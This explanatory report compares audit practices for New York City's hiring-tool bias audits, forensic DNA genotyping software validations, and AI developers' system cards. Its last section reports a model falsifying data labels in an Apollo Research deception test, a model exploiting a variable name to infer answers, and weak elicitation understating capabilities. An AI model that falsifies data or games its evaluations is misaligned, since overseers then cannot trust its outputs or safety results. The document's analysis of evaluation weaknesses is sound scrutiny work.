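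Gerchick and colleagues also found identical results in audits that used real data and were posted by different employers, including JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. They called these "silent duplicates". DCI Consulting Group conducted all of these audits, and all but one covered HireVue tools. The most likely explanation is that the employers shared pooled data, which the law allows, but the researchers could not rule out other causes. If so, JetBlue's audit may mostly describe people who applied to other employers.

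#### The auditors and their verdicts

Only 11 audit firms appear in the dataset, and three of them produced more than half of the reports: Holistic AI (20%), DCI Consulting Group (20%) and BABL AI (16%). Four audits did not name the auditor. Few reports described what the auditor had been able to examine. According to Wright and colleagues, neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's training data and the workings of its software.

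The law requires figures, and some auditors and vendors added their own verdicts. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in any group. A dashboard for another tool marked every result green based only on test data. One auditor announced whether each tool had "passed" various standards, even in audits where most applicants' demographic data were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. It may have failed some, since a client might not publish a failing audit, but readers see only the passes.

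Journalists had already led the public to read too much into these documents. One 2023 headline said companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". The law requires no such proof. It requires a measurement of bias but sets no standard for passing, and some companies then declared that their own software had passed.

### The case for a simple calculation

The prescribed calculation has advantages over the two audits that HireVue and pymetrics commissioned. Anyone with the applicant numbers can check an impact ratio by division, whereas no outsider could repeat ORCAA's interviews. The auditor doesn't need source code or the vendor's trade secrets, which keeps the audit cheap. With historical data, the ratio describes what happened to real applicants, regardless of the company's fairness policy. If every auditor uses the same formula, people can compare tools,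 and employers gain less by looking for a lenient auditor. Gerchick and colleagues could write their critique only because the law had made figures public.

Even this formula left room for interpretation. It divides by the highest rate, so no impact ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The formula also leaves out age and disability and, like the pymetrics audit, does not measure whether the tool predicts who will do the job well.

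The law sets these calculations as a minimum that auditors may add to, but nearly all the published audits stop at the required categories. Gerchick and colleagues recount proposals to go further. Filippi and colleagues suggested measures for scored tools that depend less on the shape of the score distribution and take better account of the cut-offs that employers use. Lam and colleagues, whose proposal came from within the audit industry, stressed that financial auditors must reach a formal conclusion and that an auditor should also examine how a company governs its software. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that they struggled to get the data they needed and worried that the law's loose wording would let bad actors pick whichever data suited them.

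A wider audit would catch more, but it would depend more on the auditor's judgement, and the auditor who only ever publishes passes shows why that is dangerous. The city could fix the worst defects of the New York audits without giving auditors more discretion. It could require separate figures for each job and each employer, ratios at the cut-off the employer actually uses, and selection rates for people of unknown race or sex, and it could ban random scores. The audits would still be incomplete, but an auditor could no longer comply by publishing only the last row of the table above.

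### Enforcement and the Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, an audit firm, so they have a commercial interest in how the city enforces the law.

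DCWP reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. If all 17 were real and included the one DCWP found, DCWP caught about 6% of the violations. DLA Piper reports that DCWP staff did not use their formal enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, though both were available.

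The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell University and the ACLU, so they were companies that had visibly tried to comply. Neither review covered the far larger number that published nothing, where null compliance makes violations hardest to see.

DCWP replied to the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a department that waits for complaints, and doesn't receive most of them, would see little evidence however common violations were. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor the yearly audits, and interview companies or ask for demonstrations of their tools. Citing a lack of resources, it would not research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding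 violations without them, or fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had flagged. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

### Changes in 2026

A lack of resources is now a weaker excuse for DCWP. Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave the department more money and staff, and its new commissioner, Sam Levine, ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale. A new Research and Analytics Division should help with complex investigations that depend on data. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before DCWP contacts them.

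The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in a speech that autumn Levine stressed enforcing existing laws against AI companies. On 1 October DCWP, the city's Commission on Human Rights and its taxi regulator jointly declared that relying on an algorithm does not free anyone from responsibility for breaking the law. The Commission on Human Rights matters most here because it enforces the city's ban on discrimination, so it could act on a bad impact ratio, which DCWP has no power to punish. For now DCWP seems to be focused on other things. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) cites rental cars and self-storage as examples of DCWP's recent cases, and the department's newest AI proposal concerns customer-service systems that never let a caller reach a human.

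The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a published report on how algorithmic tools, including automated hiring tools, affect employees. The bias-audit rules seem likely to stay the same for now. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which lists the rules the department plans to write or amend by June 2027, includes no change to them. Auditors can therefore continue to pool jobs, measure scores at the median and use test data without having to show that the data resemble real applicants.

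## Forensic DNA software: audits that meet the standard and miss its purpose

The main American standard for auditing forensic DNA software covers most of what an auditor ought to examine but seldom sets a minimum. This is almost the opposite of the weakness in New York City's Local Law 144, which prescribes a narrow calculation. Prosecutors use the software's results as evidence in criminal trials. In March 2025, the developers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, said laboratories had used it in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

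### From a DNA mixture to a likelihood ratio

A swab from a gun often contains DNA from several people. Forensic laboratories look at places on the genome, called loci, where people tend to differ. Each person has at most two variants, or alleles, at a locus, one from each parent. Alleles appear as peaks on a chart, so six peaks at one locus suggest that at least three people contributed.

An analyst can easily get this number wrong. The equipment sometimes produces false peaks, which make the mixture look as if it came from more people than it did. The mixture can also look as if it came from fewer people, because contributors who share an allele produce a single peak and a faint allele may produce none.

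Probabilistic genotyping software takes the data from the mixture, a suspect's DNA profile and the analyst's estimate of the number of contributors. It calculates how well different combinations of people would explain the mixture and produces a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed / probability of the DNA data if an unknown person contributed instead

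If the analyst enters three contributors, the software compares "the suspect and two unknown people" with "three unknown people". A ratio above 1 supports the claim that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. A ratio above 1 for someone who didn't contribute is a false positive, and a ratio below 1 for a true contributor is a false negative.

If 10,000 people could equally well have left the DNA, a ratio of 1,000 raises the suspect's chance of being the contributor from 1 in 10,000 to only about 9%, so it does not mean that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that he contributed. The ratio also depends on who the unknown person might be. *Brief of Amici Curiae The Legal Aid Society* (Hausman, Pollock and colleagues, 2025), written by defence lawyers, points out that a contributor's relatives can get high ratios if the software assumes that the unknown people are unrelated. For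 example, a man could get a high ratio because his brother handled the gun.

### Validation and the operational range

A laboratory must validate the software before using it in casework, even though the developer has already tested it. The results depend partly on the laboratory's equipment, settings and analysts, which the developer's tests may not reflect. In this internal validation, the laboratory makes mixtures from the DNA of known people, runs them through the software and checks the ratios.

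The validation should establish an operational range, the kinds of samples on which the laboratory has shown that the software performs acceptably. The most important characteristics of a sample include the number of contributors, the proportion of DNA from each and the total amount of DNA. If a laboratory has validated the software for up to four contributors, a five-person mixture is outside its range.

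The AAFS Standards Board, part of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, sets the requirements for these studies in its *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020), usually called ASB 018. In the board's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The laboratory's own DNA technical leader reviews and approves the evidence that the laboratory has followed the standard.

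*Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, by Angela Jin of the University of California, Berkeley, and four co-authors, treats laboratories' internal validations as audits because a laboratory did not build the software and tests it against stated expectations before anyone relies on the results. The laboratory is not a third-party auditor, since it is the developer's customer.

### How the study judged compliance

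Jin and colleagues analysed the five validation reports they found in a public repository run by an association of crime laboratory directors. The reports ran to more than 280 pages and were all about STRmix. Only Maryland claimed that its report complied with ASB 018, and three of the reports were older than the standard, so the researchers asked whether a reader could interpret each report as compliant.

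| Laboratory and year | STRmix version | Number of contributors entered in the main error tests | Mixtures made to test relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2016 | 2.4 | Estimated | None described |
| Colorado, 2018 | 2.5 | Estimated | Yes |
| Palm Beach County, 2019 | 2.6.2 | True number | None described |
| New York City, 2021 | 2.7 | Estimated | None described |
| Maryland, 2024 | 2.9.1 | True number | Yes |

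The researchers listed every action that the standard introduces with "shall" and gave each the most permissive reading they could. They counted the clause on evaluating the inputs that analysts choose as met if a report contained any experiment that changed one of those inputs. For the clause requiring "sufficient studies", they accepted a test of as few as two samples. They considered two requirements impossible to break because of how the standard defines its terms. Jin then searched the five reports for passages that could satisfy the remaining requirements, and found that all five could pass.

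The team also coded the documents, labelling passages by theme and grouping the labels. They coded the standard and AAFS's *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018* to learn what the drafters wanted from an audit, and the reports to learn what the laboratories did. They then searched the standard for the wording that allowed the laboratories' practice to differ from the drafters' aims. They sorted the results into five stages of an audit and found shortcomings at every stage.

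The study used a permissive reading of the standard, which makes it easier for a report to pass, so it shows what the wording allows rather than how a strict assessor would rule. But the person who approves conformance works for the laboratory and has a reason to read the standard generously.

### Where the audits fell short

#### Scope: testing the software without the analyst

A court needs to know whether the analyst and the software together produce reliable ratios. But when Palm Beach and Maryland measured the software's errors, they gave it the true number of contributors, which nobody knows in casework. In New York's 2021 report, the people estimating the number counted too few contributors in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and several false negatives occurred in such samples.

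ASB 018 defines the system as "software, or software and hardware", which leaves out the analyst. One clause requires laboratories to "address" four properties of the software:

- accuracy, or whether its calculations match a known correct answer
- sensitivity, or whether it supports the presence of true contributors
- specificity, or whether it supports the absence of everyone else
- precision, or how little the ratio varies between repeated runs

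A separate clause requires them to "consider the effect" of assuming the wrong number of contributors. A laboratory can satisfy the first clause with perfect inputs and the second by changing that number and noting whether the ratios rise or fall. It never has to measure how often the software errs when analysts estimate the number themselves.

The test samples are supposed to represent the laboratory's casework, but the standard does not require the laboratory to document what that casework includes, and none of the four laboratories did. Laboratories often receive mixtures of DNA from relatives, which are more likely to cause false positives. Three of the reports described only "varying" amounts of allele sharing, which would be true of almost any set of mixtures.

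The standard also doesn't specify who does the work. Colorado's report began with a memo explaining that ESR, the developer of STRmix, had submitted the summary and data files. Colorado's entries in the table look the best of the five, but the estimates may have come from the developer's staff rather than the analysts who would use the software. If so, much of the audit consists of evidence supplied by the developer.

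#### Choice of standards: no pass mark

An audit needs a criterion. ASB 018 defines validation as showing that a process meets "predetermined specifications", but no clause requires a laboratory to write any. All five reports said that true contributors "should" get high ratios, and none defined "high". The Maryland laboratory found a false positive rate as high as 1.3% and a false negative rate as high as 16%, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected".

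These rates may be acceptable, but Maryland did not publish a limit, so a reader cannot tell whether 3% or 30% would also have been "as expected". According to the foreword to ASB 018, validations should give the laboratories' customers confidence in the evidence, but none of the reports mentions what error rate a prosecutor or anyone else would accept. The word "address" allows this, because a laboratory can address accuracy by reporting a number without saying whether it is acceptable.

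#### Performance analysis: small and easy tests

The drafters wanted laboratories to test many kinds of samples repeatedly. To test accuracy, all five audits used only samples containing one person's DNA, which the software is least likely to get wrong, although the standard also lists simple two-person mixtures as suitable. New York's 2016 audit tested the effect of DNA degradation on just one sample, also from one person. It checked only the ratio calculated for the person who had supplied the DNA, so this test could not have revealed a false positive.

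The number of samples varied widely. Maryland measured precision on one four-person sample, while New York used eight samples in 2021. For sensitivity and specificity, Maryland tested 17 five-person mixtures and New York tested 40. Palm Beach suggested that it did not need a new precision test because it had validated an earlier version of STRmix and run other tests on the new one.

Suppose a fault affects each five-person mixture with a probability of one in ten, independently of the others. A laboratory that tests *n* such mixtures will miss the fault with probability 0.9ⁿ, which is 90% for one mixture, about 17% for 17, and about 1.5% for 40. ASB 018 requires "sufficient studies" but gives no minimum, and it does not make laboratories explain why their own number is enough.

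#### Judgment: errors that nobody called failures

After measuring the errors, a laboratory is supposed to decide which are unacceptable and stop using the software on samples that cause them. None of the five reports contains such a decision. New York wrote in 2016 that its false positives were "not a failure of STRmix". In 2021 it described some wrong results as "non-intuitive" and others as "not unexpected". If a laboratory treats every error as expected behaviour, it has no failures to use in setting limits on which samples the software can be used for.

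New York also argued in 2021 that a trained analyst would notice when the software's intermediate results looked wrong, correct the problem and rerun the software. Analysts may be able to do this, but the laboratory did not test whether they could. After finding several false negatives, Colorado advised its analysts to "exhibit caution" but did not tell them which samples to reject.

Some laboratories set a limit on the ratios they would report. New York, for example, treated any ratio between 0.001 and 1,000 as uninformative. This helps screen out weak false positives, but it doesn't prevent a jury from hearing a very large false ratio, which can occur when a suspect shares many alleles with a true contributor.

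The standard repeatedly describes validation as a way to determine the software's "limitations", but it doesn't define the word or require a laboratory to list the limitations it finds. A laboratory can comply by running the tests and leave the analyst in each case to decide what the results mean.

#### Communication: too little for an outsider to check

ASB 018 requires laboratories to document their studies, but only recommends documenting them well enough for someone else to reproduce them. New York claimed in 2016 that people who had not contributed DNA to a sample got very low or zero likelihood ratios. Its own charts showed several false positives, and it did not publish the exact figures. Reports also described mixtures as "varying" in composition without giving the range, so a defence lawyer could not check whether the laboratory had tested anything like the sample in a client's case.

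Most validation reports are hard to obtain. STRmix's developers say 91 American laboratories use it, so Jin and colleagues would expect about 100 reports, but the repository held only five. The California Department of Justice's *STRmix V2.0.6 BFS Casework Internal Validation Summaries* (2016) became public through a records request.

### Compliance as evidence in court

American federal judges decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough to put before a jury. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, they can consider whether a method has been tested, peer reviewed and generally accepted, what its error rate is, and whether standards govern its use. Compliance with ASB 018 is relevant to the last factor.

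In *United States v. Anderson* (Brann, 2023), a federal judge in Pennsylvania admitted a result from TrueAllele, the main rival to STRmix. Police had found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's ID, and the state laboratory could not say whether the DNA mixture on the gun included his. Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, calculated a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion.

Cybergenetics had prepared a paragraph-by-paragraph explanation of how its software complied with ASB 018. A later version, *TrueAllele Casework System* (2023), is nine pages long. One clause requires laboratories to check their settings on fresh data, and the company answered that "sufficient testing is done on a variety of data sets". Judge Brann accepted this because the defence offered no evidence against it, and he counted compliance in favour of admitting the result. Both the requirement and the answer were vague, and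 the standard contained no number he could compare with the company's claim.

A federal appeals court upheld the decision in March 2026. Bove (2026), in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, wrote for the court that the defence could dispute compliance by cross-examining witnesses at trial. Anderson had already pleaded guilty, so no jury heard that cross-examination. Besides compliance, the government cited 42 validation studies in support of TrueAllele, eight of them peer-reviewed. Five unaffiliated programs had also given similar ratios for the same DNA.

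An operational range can help a defendant. In *United States of America v. Francisco Ortiz*, Curiel (2024) excluded a STRmix result. The San Diego police laboratory had validated STRmix for up to five contributors and treated six-person samples as unsuitable. Its analyst estimated that five people had left DNA on a gun and obtained a ratio of 542 million for Ortiz. Dan Krane, a defence expert who co-wrote the 2026 study, saw twelve peaks at several loci, which suggested at least six people. The analyst thought two of the twelve were false peaks.

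Nobody had told the analyst that Ortiz had been in a car with a mother and daughter, who necessarily share alleles. The judge also cited a study of 31 laboratories in which analysts misjudged 64% of five-person samples and every six-person sample, always by counting too few people. He concluded that the sample in this case probably had six or more contributors and was therefore outside the range.

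The defence could make this argument because San Diego had set a limit based on the type of sample. But the laboratory based that limit on what it had tested, not on where the process failed. In its 2016 validation, the analyst miscounted the people in 45% of the five-person mixtures, and the laboratory still accepted such mixtures.

Courts have since ruled both ways. In March 2025 a federal judge in New York excluded DNA evidence from a comforter that six relatives had used. According to *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston* (Hausman, Pollock and colleagues), she relied partly on gaps in the laboratory's capability and partly on the fact that nobody disputed whose DNA was there. The government appealed. Also in March 2025, a New Jersey court refused to exclude STRmix results in *State of New Jersey v. Paul J Caneiro* (Lemieux, 2025).

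### The case for flexible wording

Laboratories have good reasons to want some freedom in what they test. They use different equipment and receive different samples, and a laboratory that accepts only two-person mixtures should not have to test five-person ones. Fixed limits can also become outdated. Until 2016, five-person samples crashed San Diego's computers, and a standard based on that limit would soon have been too strict.

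The annex to ASB 018 describes software like TrueAllele as calibrated on historical data, ideally from the same laboratory. In the Anderson case, the founder of Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele, testified that the program needs no calibration because it estimates the necessary values from the evidence itself. Under a strict calibration rule, the program would have failed because of its design, whether or not its answers were right.

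Even vague clauses can make a laboratory improve its work. According to the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details*, a state laboratory in Austin reported in October 2023 that it had implemented only part of ASB 018. It had not yet met the provisions on documentation and conformance, but it reported full implementation in May 2025. Another laboratory declared on a one-page *OSAC Registry Compliance Form* that it could follow the whole standard.

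These are strong arguments against requiring every laboratory to run the same tests, but they do not justify leaving the pass mark unstated. A standard could let each laboratory choose its own acceptable error rate and range of samples, as long as it writes them down before testing and reports whether the software met them. Outsiders could then see when the software had failed.

### What the study can support

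Five reports from four laboratories cannot represent all American practice. The reports resemble one another because the laboratories relied on the same older guidelines and on a reporting template from STRmix's developers. The researchers read documents and did not observe the audits, so the laboratories may have done work they did not document.

A laboratory may also state limits on use outside its validation report. NYC OCME's *STRmix v 2.7 Probabilistic Genotyping Standard Operating Instructions* (2026), New York's current manual, allows analysts to use STRmix only on evidence they have processed with a particular kit. A validation report that states no limit therefore doesn't prove that the laboratory has none, but its readers cannot see how the test results led to any limit the laboratory does set.

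The team also had to infer the drafters' goals, partly from a factsheet that disclaims any interpretation of the standard. Krane and another co-author, Nathaniel Adams, often testify as experts in cases involving this software, and Adams was a defence witness in Anderson's case. Their experience helped the team recognise weak tests but may also have made them more critical. These limitations don't affect the quotations from the standard, which anyone can check. The study does not show that STRmix is generally inaccurate.

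Four of the five reports predate ASB 018 or do not mention it, yet all four could pass, so those laboratories would have had to change little to comply. Jin and colleagues ask whether the drafters meant to improve practice or to legitimise what laboratories already did. During drafting, a commenter raised the related objection that the standard would not apply retroactively to laboratories already using the software (comment record for the AAFS Standards Board's *ASB Standard 018, Validation Standards for Probabilistic Genotyping Systems, First Edition*, 2018). The final version only "advised" those laboratories to review their earlier validations.

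Jin and colleagues recommend that drafters of standards state what each stage of an audit should achieve, then work out the least an auditor could do and still comply. Drafters should also specify who does each task, the minimum work required, and the steps that later requirements depend on, such as writing down the intended range of samples. Checking for minimal compliance in this way would also be useful for other standards, including those used to certify AI management systems.

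Their last recommendation is to involve people who will challenge the results, especially defence lawyers, in writing the standard. Laboratories tend to prefer requirements that fit their existing work, and defence lawyers have good reason to ask what "sufficient" means. SWGDAM, the FBI-sponsored working group whose guidelines many laboratories follow, has drafted the *Internal Validation of Fully Continuous Probabilistic Genotyping Systems Module*, which sets out minimum requirements for these validations.

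## AI developers' own safety test reports

The companies that develop the most capable AI models mostly test their own products against thresholds they set themselves. They publish the results in a system card, also called a model card or model report, which accompanies a new model. Diakopoulos would call this assurance, not an audit, but companies cite system cards as evidence that a model is safe enough to release, and outsiders have little other evidence. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Conrad Stosz of the AI research nonprofit Transluce called evaluation results some of the industry's best evidence on safety and said that transparency was "quite poor overall right now".

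### From a danger to a verdict

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model on 3 September 2026, shows how the argument usually works. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a model counts as "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat, such as a dangerous pathogen.

Nobody can safely run that experiment, so OpenAI reasons about what usually stops a novice. It hypothesises that one of the main obstacles is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially in working out why an experiment failed. Along with other evidence, such as laboratory studies and outside testing, it uses four sets of questions to test the model for this skill. Each set has an "indicative threshold" based on human experts' scores. A high score is worrying because it suggests that the model could stand in for an expert.

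| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

In three of the tests, the threshold is roughly the score that only the best fifth of the experts reached. In the tacit knowledge test, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would get. Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds once refusals counted as correct, and OpenAI treated Astra as High.

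The next level, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without human involvement. To test for this, OpenAI had Astra predict the results of biological experiments in four tests, three of them new. Astra fell short of the threshold in all four, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical.

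The developer has named a danger, chosen tests to stand in for it, set a threshold, tried to get the model's best performance, and drawn a conclusion from the score. That conclusion is much more reliable when the score is high, because a model that fails a problem might have solved it with a better prompt or another attempt. OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations are "a lower bound on potential capabilities", but it needs an upper bound to conclude that Astra is not Critical.

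Once a model crosses a threshold, the developer needs a different argument for releasing it. Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, but OpenAI still released it, arguing that the model behaves well and that refusals, monitoring and access restrictions reduce the risk enough.

Developers also argue that a new model poses little risk by comparing it with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, argues that Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, a model already on general release, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk (the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions). The argument is fair if the judgement about Fable 5 was right, but any mistake in that judgement carries over to Opus 5. A model can also be weaker overall but better at one dangerous task. Anthropic's later card for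 Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported "increased uncertainty" in at least one area after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Tests that measure something else

These four tests for the Critical level all concern biological design. OpenAI's own analysis of the threat also lists creative ideas, laboratory and operational assistance, and laboratory automation. A model that predicts experiments poorly could still help an expert in those ways.

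Even the design tests differ from the tasks that would be dangerous. In one, the model ranks how well the proteins of three bat coronaviruses let them enter cells, using receptors from 35 mammals. OpenAI concedes that this is less relevant to a threat than the real design problem, in which someone would be trying to make a new virus. The difference is partly deliberate, since a more realistic test could itself be dangerous, but it makes a low score weaker evidence of safety.

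OpenAI also retired two older tests and explained why, which developers seldom have much incentive to do. In one, the model designed DNA sequences, and another AI system predicted how well they would bind to certain proteins. A better score could have meant that the model had learned to copy the other system's mistakes. In the other test, the model had to pick out working proteins from groups of five without being told that each group contained exactly one. Some versions of the model inferred this from a variable whose name included "single_true".

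Astra scored 0% on that protein test. Picking one protein at random from each group would score about 20%, so the result probably reflects how the model answered more than what it knew about proteins, unless the scoring was stricter than OpenAI describes. OpenAI still reported the result as below the threshold, though by then it had better tests to rely on.

A test can also make a model look more capable than it is. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in a web browser component, but in one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead recalled a different one from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws made public after Astra's training data ended.

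### Thresholds and human comparisons

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. His main complaint, in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, was that the companies published strong scores and then declared the models safe without explaining how the scores led to that conclusion.

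OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create biological threats. Its o3 model matched or beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and it scored so high on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test could measure little further improvement. OpenAI did not explain why it judged o3 to be below the danger level, or what score would have changed that judgment. In cybersecurity, its Deep Research system solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, and OpenAI again did not state what score would be too high.

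Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its biology tests but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests its decision depended on. On one set of three simulated networks, it reported only that Claude Opus 4's performance was "generally higher" than an earlier model's, which had already beaten two of them. Stein-Perlman granted that Google DeepMind's cybersecurity scores were low enough to suggest safety, though the company did not state its thresholds.

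Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its scores on six biology tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how it compared with human experts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added experts' scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though on one test the experts had answered a harder version. Even with that caveat, most readers would be far more concerned to learn that the model was about as good as experts or better than to learn that it had improved on earlier models.

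A test's format can also hide an improvement between models. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer, and both scored 59%. When SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the test, later required them to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's format had hidden the improvement, probably because the test was too easy in that format to distinguish the two models.

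OpenAI has since fixed much of this. For GPT-6 Astra, it used the harder format, published numerical thresholds for all the biology tests, and gave the number of experts behind most of the human scores. It said thresholds for the three new Critical tests were "difficult" to set and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. These thresholds still rest on judgement, but readers can now see and challenge them.

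The improvement is uneven. To assess whether Astra could speed up AI research, OpenAI had it debug 41 faults from the company's own experiments. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. OpenAI writes that this is below its threshold for High, but the text of the card does not give the threshold, so a reader of the text cannot tell whether Astra fell short by one fault or by nine. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, at least lists the tests used to assess each threshold separately from those that are only informational, which answers one of Stein-Perlman's complaints.

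### Getting the model's best performance

A low score supports a claim of safety only if the testers elicited the model's full ability, and several companies have elicited much less. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 on a set of AI research tasks, slightly more than the 0.21 it got from the older Sonnet 3.6. But the evaluation group METR had already got 0.51 from the older model. Anthropic noted that the two sets of scores were not directly comparable. AI Lab Watch assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, possibly for a good reason, and criticizes the company for not explaining the difference.

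Meta concluded from its own tests that a model lacked dangerous hacking skills. Other researchers repeated some of the tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. According to Stein-Perlman, the model turned out not to be dangerous, so Meta's conclusion was right even though its evidence could not support it. Weak elicitation is hard to notice from outside in cases like this because nothing goes wrong.

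Scores also depend on how many attempts the model is allowed. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on an AI research test, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. A model that solves a task on 10% of its attempts has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). The higher figure is closer to what a user can get from the model when correct answers are easy to recognise, for instance because the program runs, but the single-attempt score is the fairer measure when a wrong answer would ruin an experiment.

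Refusals cause a similar problem. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model that declines to answer a question about pathogens can appear not to know the answer. On the tacit knowledge test, GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ by the equivalent of 16 of the 60 questions. If the model refused 16 and answered 38 of the rest correctly, it would score 63% with refusals counted as wrong, 86% with refusals left out, and 90% with refusals counted as correct. The threshold is 80%, so whether the model reaches it depends on how the tester counts refusals. OpenAI used the most cautious method. For the Critical tests, it reported results from a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse.

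OpenAI gives less detail about its other elicitation work. It writes that it tried several methods, including different prompts and software tools, "where relevant". It lists the tools Astra could use in some tests, but it does not describe the prompts in its text on the four laboratory tests. Developers may have decent reasons to withhold such details, since a good elicitation method could help an attacker or a competitor. Reed and colleagues suggest that the company show the details to an independent outsider, who could publicly confirm that the work followed good practice.

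### The version on sale

Developers keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before release, so testers often examine an earlier version. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with some safety filters switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. The variants with full safeguards had refused these requests all along. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

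The testing worked well in this case because it led to a repair and SecureBio tested the repaired version. But a report based only on the first variant would have described a model that never went on sale, and a late change that made the model less safe could have invalidated an earlier good result.

Sometimes a score reported for one model partly reflects another model's answers. Anthropic's filters screened questions to Claude Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the engineering of AI models. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) explains that in Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the filters caught. Outside testers who used those apps were therefore scoring a mixture of two models. That may be the right thing to measure for someone who wants to know what ordinary users get, but it is weak evidence of what Fable 5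 could do for an attacker who got past the filters.

### What a clean result allows

When developers argue that a model behaves well, they often report that it never misbehaved in a test. As with the forensic laboratories' test mixtures, how reassuring this is depends on the number of trials. If a model fails with probability *p* on each use, it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability

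(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A clean result in 300 trials therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1%. The true rate may be zero, but the result is also compatible with 10,000 failures in a million similar uses. As a rule of thumb, the highest failure rate compatible with *n* clean trials is 3/*n*, so to rule out a rate above one in a million, a developer would need about three million clean trials.

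Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had Astra label data in a simulated research project. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs (0.17%). At that rate, a tester who stopped after 300 runs would have had a 60% chance of seeing no falsification. In another 20,000 runs, in which the prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels. This is much stronger evidence than 300 runs without falsification would be, but it is still compatible with about 150 failures in a million such runs.

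The calculation assumes the trials are independent. Suppose a developer writes ten scenarios and runs each one 30 times. If the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the 300 trials provide no more information than ten would, and a clean result is compatible with failure in about 26% of scenarios of that kind. Repeating a scenario is easier than writing a new one, so a large number of trials can easily give a false impression of how thorough the testing was.

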